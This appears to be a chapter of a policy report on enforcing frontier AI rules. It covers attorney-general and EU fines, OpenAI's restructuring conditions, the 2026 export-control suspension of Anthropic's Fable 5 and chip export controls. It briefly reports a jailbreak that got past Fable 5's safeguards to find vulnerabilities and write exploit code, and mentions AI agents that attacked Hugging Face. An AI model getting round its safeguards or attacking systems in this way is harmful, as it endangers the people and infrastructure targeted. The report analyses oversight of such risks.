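Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states the attorney general has to investigate and persuade a judge, and neither law provides for a licence that the state could withdraw.

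Attorneys general can also use older laws against deceptive business practices. In 2024 the Texas attorney general accused Pieces Technologies, a company that sold AI summaries to hospitals, of exaggerating their accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose the product's limits, and it paid no fine. The approach worked because the company had advertised an error rate that the state could challenge. An attorney general would have a harder case against a developer that made no specific promise about safety.

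The most demanding conditions that any American official has attached to a frontier developer came from charity law. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Delaware's attorney general could have challenged the plan because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's because the charity held assets there. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose it, on conditions that included the following:

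- The non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can require precautions, including halting a release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, though he can observe its meetings.
- The company must give the attorneys general notice of major governance changes.

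The committee's power to halt a release goes further than anything in SB 53. The attorneys general got these terms because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure and some of its investors had made funding depend on the restructuring. They have no similar leverage over developers that were never charities. Enforcement also depends on OpenAI's own committee being willing to stop a profitable launch, when officials outside the company might not know of any reason to stop it.

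### Private auditors

A legislature can also make developers hire auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would. Private audit firms can pay market salaries and hire faster than a government. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays may lose the contract if it reports bad news. In 2000, the year before false accounts brought down the energy company Enron, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the company and another $27 million for other work for it.

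The evidence on how to reduce this problem is unusually good. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a randomised experiment with pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, plants chose and paid their auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

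A law on frontier AI could copy this by charging developers a fee and letting the regulator choose the auditor. But the auditors in Gujarat compared a physical measurement with a fixed limit, and there is no equivalent limit for loss of control. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a regulator assigning auditors at random would have few to choose from. The method should work better for checking whether a company followed its plan than for judging whether the plan was good enough.

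### Competition and merger law

Competition authorities can block a purchase that would reduce competition, or act against a company that abuses a dominant position. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm for about $40 billion, and Nvidia gave up two months later. Merger cases give authorities strong leverage because a delay can end a deal, but they do not assess whether a model is safe.

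Competition law can also obstruct safety measures. If two leading developers agreed to postpone their next models, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement between rivals to restrict supply. The legal risk is smaller if they share only information about dangers, or if a government orders the delay by law. EU competition fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, so a company's lawyers might worry more about joining a pause than about breaching the AI Act.

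### What a fine would cost

A developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about $178 million a day. The largest penalties it could face look very different when expressed as time:

| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine on a model provider (3%) | $1.95 billion | About 11 days |
| June House draft, $1 million a day for a full year | $365 million | About 2 days |
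| One violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | About 8 minutes |

A company that wanted only to maximise profit would also consider its chance of being caught. Suppose a proper safety test would delay a model by a month and cost 5% of that month's revenue, or about $271 million. If skipping the test carried a 10% chance of the maximum EU fine, the expected fine would be $195 million, which is less than the test would cost, so the company would skip it. The test would be cheaper only if the chance of the fine exceeded about 14%.

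Actual fines also tend to be well below the maximum. The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of turnover, so Temu's €200 million fine would be the maximum for a company with turnover of about €3.3 billion. Temu's parent company has many times that revenue.

These sums leave out most of what a company might fear. A public finding that it hid an incident could drive away business customers and help people who sue it. A regulator might count each missed report as a separate violation, which would multiply a $1 million penalty. Being banned from a market would cost more still. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from the EU, the revenue lost to a ban there would equal the maximum fine after about 55 days. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system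 could hurt more than a fine. He is probably right about the first year, given how slowly the Temu case moved.

### Staff, pay and dependence on the company

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September. The company in the example would earn $10 million, CAISI's annual budget, in about 80 minutes.

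Pay makes it hard for regulators to expand their staff. Most US federal employees cannot earn a salary much above $195,000, while *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Governments recruit people who care about the work, but may struggle to keep them.

A regulator with a small staff has to rely on what the company provides. In an open letter that Uuk describes, researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding EU duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. The Commission can now demand the access needed for such checks, but somebody still has to run the tests and understand the results.

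Dependence can turn into capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Officials may hope for a job at a developer, or adopt its view of which risks are realistic. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A strict reading of this rule would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best.

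Political pressure can have a similar effect. The Commission also handles trade with the United States, and Bloomberg noted that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Commissioners could decide that a fine was legally sound but not worth a trade dispute.

### Enforcement against the five tests

The EU has strong formal legal authority, but a court may have to decide how much of a company's internal testing it covers. State attorneys general can rely on more familiar law, though the OpenAI conditions show that they may get more from a company that needs their consent than from one they have to sue.

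The AI Office has the right to better information than voluntary testers receive. It has not yet used that right to demand access to a model, so nobody knows how useful the access would be or how hard a company would resist. The office would learn more from one thorough evaluation than from another round of questions.

Enforcement is slow unless the regulator acts before a model is released, as in China, or uses an emergency order. The AI Office took about three weeks to send its first requests and another three months to get answers about the incidents. Developers released new models in the meantime.

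Regulators' leverage comes mainly from controlling access to the market. A fine of 3% of revenue is large enough to get a board's attention, unlike a single $1 million penalty. The EU has less leverage over a Chinese developer that publishes open models and earns little revenue in Europe.

The EU's powers should outlast any one Commission, since removing them would take a new law. American federal enforcement is more exposed to political change, partly because the president can dismiss agency heads. But officials can stop using a law that remains in force, so a company will learn more from what the AI Office does with the November replies than from the maximum fine.

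## Restricting a model by executive directive

The European Commission can order a model off the market but has never done so. The US government has no law written for that purpose, yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks by sending the company a letter. The department relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. It is still unclear whether that law covers a person abroad typing a question into a chatbot, because Anthropic complied and no court ruled on the question.

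### Where an order to a company gets its force

An executive order binds companies only through existing statutes, so an administration that wants to restrict a particular model must find one that authorises the restriction and penalises disobedience. Apart from the Defense Production Act, four statutes are plausible candidates.

| Power | What officials must find | Whether it reaches an American company's own model |
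|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | A technology is essential to national security, or an item may end up in a dangerous use abroad | Yes, if the company exports the model or releases its technology to a foreign national |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A national emergency exists because of an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | Only for dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest |
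| Rules on information technology supply chains (2019) | Technology from a supplier under a foreign adversary's control poses an unacceptable risk | Hardly ever, because the rules concern foreign products |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Publishing a patent application would harm national security | Only for an invention described in such an application |

The 1977 act could cover remote access to a model more easily than export-control law could. The Treasury already uses the act to restrict some cloud services to Russia, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. But Congress barred presidents from using it to control "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers. The Supreme Court also held in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, so the government cannot count on judges to read it broadly.

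The Commerce Department used the supply-chain rules in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. The department could presumably use them against a Chinese model. The rules are a poor fit for Anthropic because no foreign adversary controls it.

Invention secrecy orders apply to American companies. When a defence agency advises that publication would be harmful, the patent office withholds the patent and forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. Violators can face up to two years in prison. The owner can claim compensation for losses the order causes. About 6,000 such orders were in force in the early 2020s. A frontier developer can avoid one by keeping its methods as trade secrets, and a patent application would not normally contain a model's weights. A secrecy order could slow the spread of a training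 technique but would do little to stop the release of a model.

The remaining option is export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally announces a new restriction in a published rule, but when it wants to act faster, it can privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has regularly used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, usually naming particular buyers, and has often followed them with a public rule. Companies seldom ignore these letters, because an individual who wilfully breaks the export-control act faces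 up to 20 years in prison.

### The 18 days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model that had attracted attention in April for its hacking abilities was an earlier one, Mythos Preview, although Mondaq (2026) also calls it Mythos 5.

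By 12 June the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides dispute what happened next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that an unnamed White House official told Politico the government had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls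 the episode a misunderstanding and says officials had provided only verbal evidence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of the company's own staff.

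Americans could legally have kept using the two models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

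The government let the version with fewer safeguards return first. Roughly 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos 5, according to Maldonado in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, because they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and a significant amount of computing power, though no Commerce Department rule required any of these commitments.

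### Whether using a model is exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds given in Lutnick's first letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. To justify a ban on foreign customers under these provisions, the department has to make three arguments that are each harder to make than they first appear.

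First, the model has to be something the regulations control. The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown describes as a first. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

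Second, letting someone use the model has to count as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who works with Fable 5's weights in San Francisco plausibly receives controlled technology. A customer in Toronto who sends a prompt gets text back but never sees the weights or source code.

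BIS had long treated that difference as decisive. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule on remote access that BIS issued in November. The rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that serve certain Chinese companies, so it controls the hardware and does not have to treat the remote use as an export.

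The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model reveals more than it seems to, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

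Rozenshtein considers a better argument for the government, that an individual answer can be controlled technology. If Fable 5 told a user how to build a cyber tool that the regulations cover, that text might need a licence even if the weights never moved. But most answers contain nothing of the kind. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about that. Lutnick's letter also controlled the models and did not mention particular outputs.

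Third, the restriction has to match the risk. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos 5's reported hacking abilities give the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person.

The order therefore looks soundest where it covered foreign employees with access to the weights, and weakest where it covered ordinary customers. This is nearly the reverse of what officials needed, because the people who might have misused the jailbreak were members of the public, and some of the employees may have been among those best able to fix it.

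### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit that ended early

Six days after the letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) contains the full text. The members asked whether other public models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the controls, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, section 4817 requires before it controls an emerging technology. They wanted answers by 26 June.

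Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter, according to S&P Global (2026). That may well be true of the usual letter about a chip shipment, but it is less convincing for a letter that relied partly on section 4817, if the four members have read that section correctly.

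Anthropic did not go to court. A few weeks earlier it had confidentially filed to go public, at a valuation above $900 billion, and a long fight with the government would have been bad preparation for the offering. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued instead in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and invoking the exemption for informational materials in the 1977 act.

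Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not rule on the department's reading of the law. This could easily happen again, because an administration can impose a control, obtain what it wants and lift the control before a judge reaches the main question.

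### Speed under uncertainty

The best argument for the order is that officials had to decide before they knew how serious the flaw was. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to it. If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos-level hacking, a month of consultation would have given attackers a month to use it. A developer can also easily restore a model that runs on its own servers after a shutdown, as Anthropic did, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.

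The strength of this argument depends on what the Amazon researchers found. Anthropic says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only that minor vulnerabilities were identified, so the exploit code was an awkward omission. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it named the models it used, and outsiders could repeat at least some of the work if they had the Amazon report.

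The government's evidence is harder to assess because officials never publicly identified a specific threat. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw that worries officials. But the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so it already knew something about them.

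Even if officials were right to act quickly, they could have explained their decision in the days that followed. A developer that wants to avoid the same treatment needs to know how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government intervenes. Anthropic itself supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, but only under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants the government to have an option between inaction and a shutdown. The temporary emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would be one such option.

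### Harm to users abroad and the suspicion of favouritism

Foreign customers lost a tool they had paid for, with no notice or chance to object, and some had been using it for defence. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, told the government that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported. Many of them had a commercial interest in getting the models back. Still, attackers could keep using any other models they had, while defenders who had built their work around Fable 5 had to change systems.

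In the longer term, foreign companies and governments may become wary of depending on American models. The order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies transatlantic relations. Both effects are hard to measure after 18 days. In July Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that a plan for "trusted partners", which the G7 countries had discussed, would add to fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without.

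The accusation of favouritism comes from Anthropic's history with the administration. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

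All of this evidence is circumstantial. The judge was ruling on the Pentagon's conduct, and the Commerce Department acted after a warning from one of Anthropic's investors. The department also lifted the controls within three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with trying to ruin the company. But when officials give no reasons, it is almost impossible to tell whether they acted for security or out of a grudge.

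### The request to OpenAI

The administration handled OpenAI's next model without a formal order. On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told his staff that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners. The Decoder reported that Altman said the government would approve access "customer by customer".

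Neither office has statutory power to decide who may buy a model. When Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would become generally available the next day.

The official was right about the law, but Kessler described the pressure on companies more realistically at his hearing that month. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409. The government's power over Anthropic, which no court had confirmed, had thus become a reason for other companies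 to volunteer.

### The directive against the five tests

Legal authority is the weakest part of the tool. The government can plausibly claim authority over weights and some dangerous answers, but it has a poor claim to authority over ordinary remote use. A company willing to lose a few months of sales might well win in court, but Anthropic's example showed how unattractive that choice is. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, it would remove much of the doubt about remote access.

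A directive also doesn't give officials any information. They acted on a report from Amazon, and detailed meetings with Anthropic's engineers began only after the shutdown prompted them. A misleading tip could lead officials to shut down a harmless model just as quickly.

No other U.S. government tool has restricted a model already on sale as quickly as an executive directive. The letter arrived three days after the release, and Anthropic switched the models off that evening.

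The government has enormous leverage over a developer that sells access from its own servers and has customers abroad, but much less over an open model that people have already downloaded. Export controls also don't cover much of what a company does internally. An order like Lutnick's would have barred OpenAI's foreign staff from working with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but American staff could have continued the tests.

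The executive can withdraw a directive as quickly as it issues one. Lutnick kept the right to alter the list of approved Mythos 5 users "at any time", and a successor could abandon his approach without changing a regulation. Companies can also adapt to directives. While its models were offline, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. If Anthropic can now identify foreign users, a second letter like the first would cut off only them, and the model would stay on sale to Americans.

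## Controlling chips, data centres, capital and people

An order like Lutnick's does little about a model that people have already downloaded. Chips are easier to control because people can't copy them the way they copy a model. A few companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design the processors that most developers use to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. One chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the companies that make, assemble and ship it keep records of where it goes. Training a frontier model also takes a building full of chips with a very large power supply, which is hard to hide.

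Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to limit how many advanced chips reach China. These controls don't restrain American developers at home, but state and local authorities can, by controlling permits and access to electricity.

### How a chip licence works

BIS grades chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rules also considered how fast chips exchange data, and Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-speed test with one for performance density, or processing power relative to chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences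 And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for selling the H200 to China. A sale goes through roughly these steps:

1. The seller checks the chip against the performance thresholds. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. If its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS will consider the application case by case. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful, so BIS presumes that it will refuse.
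2. The seller checks the destination. Only buyers in China and Macau get the case-by-case review. If a Chinese company wants the same chip for its data centre in Malaysia, BIS again presumes refusal.
3. The seller names the buyer and any remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The buyer has to screen its own customers so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely.
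4. The seller certifies that the sale will not delay any American order, and that its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. BIS and the other reviewing departments then approve or refuse the licence.
5. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment. The government also collects a 25% duty when the chips arrive there from the factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.
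6. After the sale, officials can inspect the buyer. If they suspect that chips are going elsewhere, they can add the company to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by American export rules. BIS normally refuses those licences.

The certification in the fourth step has little to do with China's military. It mainly protects the supply of chips to American developers.

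### Finding chips after the sale

Officials know what a seller declared, but a chip can change hands afterwards. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows how slowly officials may respond to suspected diversion. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the American inquiry into whether the company had diverted chips began in 2024, and that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list a month later. BIS added the company to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 18 months after the request for records. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

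BIS listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that day. A committee of five departments made the decision, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. That standard does not require proof of smuggling, so the committee could probably have acted much earlier. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* repeats a Reuters report that officials had held off listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If that is right, diplomatic concerns delayed listings at least as much as a lack of evidence did.

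A listing can also lead to a court dispute. One of the seven, Apex, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and obtains computing capacity for its parent in Southeast Asia. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said it would use all legal avenues, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

### Chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan

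China could escape the controls by making its own advanced chips, so the United States also restricts the machines that make them. It cannot do this alone, because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential tools. If only American toolmakers stopped selling to China, Chinese factories could buy more from the American companies' foreign rivals.

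In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security brought its rules closer to Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The bureau also claims power over some foreign machines if their makers used American technology, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that claim. ASML needs American components, so it can't easily ignore the claim. But the company expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Dutch government has to consider the potential lost revenue when Washington asks for tighter restrictions.

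### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can use advanced AI chips without importing them. After the first export controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and their data centres rented computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025) that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

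On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is low compared with the computing power used in a frontier training run. It applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so such a company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be useful for running a finished model but awkward for training one, because chips in a training run constantly exchange data.

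The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres. Operators with Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters now need a licence to send most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies don't need one for their own data centres if they meet reporting requirements.

### The H200 as a test of durability

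Presidents Biden and Trump had both kept the most powerful American chips out of China. Trump changed that policy in December 2025 without needing a vote in Congress.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to approved Chinese customers |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS replaces the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review |
| 11 May 2026 | BIS has approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, none of them shipped |
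| July 2026 | The head of BIS says that shipments have begun but are very few |
| 25 October 2026 | A quarter ends in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped these shipments |

The approval figures come from licence records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Critics pointed out that more than 30% of the approved chips were for four buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that three of the four were not yet on the list when BIS approved their licences. Tencent, which was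 already listed, got approval for all 150,000 chips it had asked for, while Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of about 950,000.

Beijing then limited the trade. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had not approved large imports, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because the $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 per chip if it had paid for all 600,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the estimate is too high. Either way, Chinese companies received far fewer chips than Washington had approved.

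Congress may soon take some of this discretion away from the president. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop from the annual defence bill a measure that would have given American buyers priority. A year later, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the final defence package. By 4 December neither chamber had passed the package.

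- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Eastland gives the length of the sales ban as at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised version as permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines, then apply American controls to foreign toolmakers. Its sponsors softened a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so companies could still do so with American permission.

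The package will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The H200 falls below Blackwell, so a president could apparently still allow its sale.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. In July 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, cited an estimate that Huawei's manufacturer would make 200,000 AI processors that year, while American companies planned to deploy over 14 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025). The estimate for Huawei looks too low. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Even at the 2026 rate, Huawei would ship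 about 1.1 million a year, less than a tenth of the American figure for 2025. Other Chinese companies also make chips, but a typical Huawei processor is weaker than Nvidia's best.

Smuggling has narrowed the gap, though estimates of its scale vary widely. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. Prices suggest this was not enough to meet demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Beijing's import limits explain part of that increase. Chinese companies also buy large numbers of weaker chips legally. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than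 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, worth more than $35 billion in total at list price.

Yet the leading Chinese models were only about three to eight months behind the American ones in mid-2026, according to assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. Renting, smuggling and distillation may have made up for much of the missing hardware. Following is also easier than leading, because a follower knows which methods worked. The controls have clearly made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. There is much less evidence that they have delayed Chinese models by more than a few months, and nobody can observe how good those models would have been without the controls.

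The main objection to export controls is that they encourage China to build substitutes. The Townhall article, by a former congressman, compares the controls with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers began advertising satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. The comparison only partly fits chips, because foreign companies could already build good satellites, whereas Chinese chipmakers need machines that ASML will not sell them.

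Moolenaar draws the opposite conclusion from Huawei's progress. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes a letter in which he argued that Huawei's gains came from a chip it had illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and that its next one would be worse. Huawei has since shipped more processors, but shipment numbers do not show whether each one is better.

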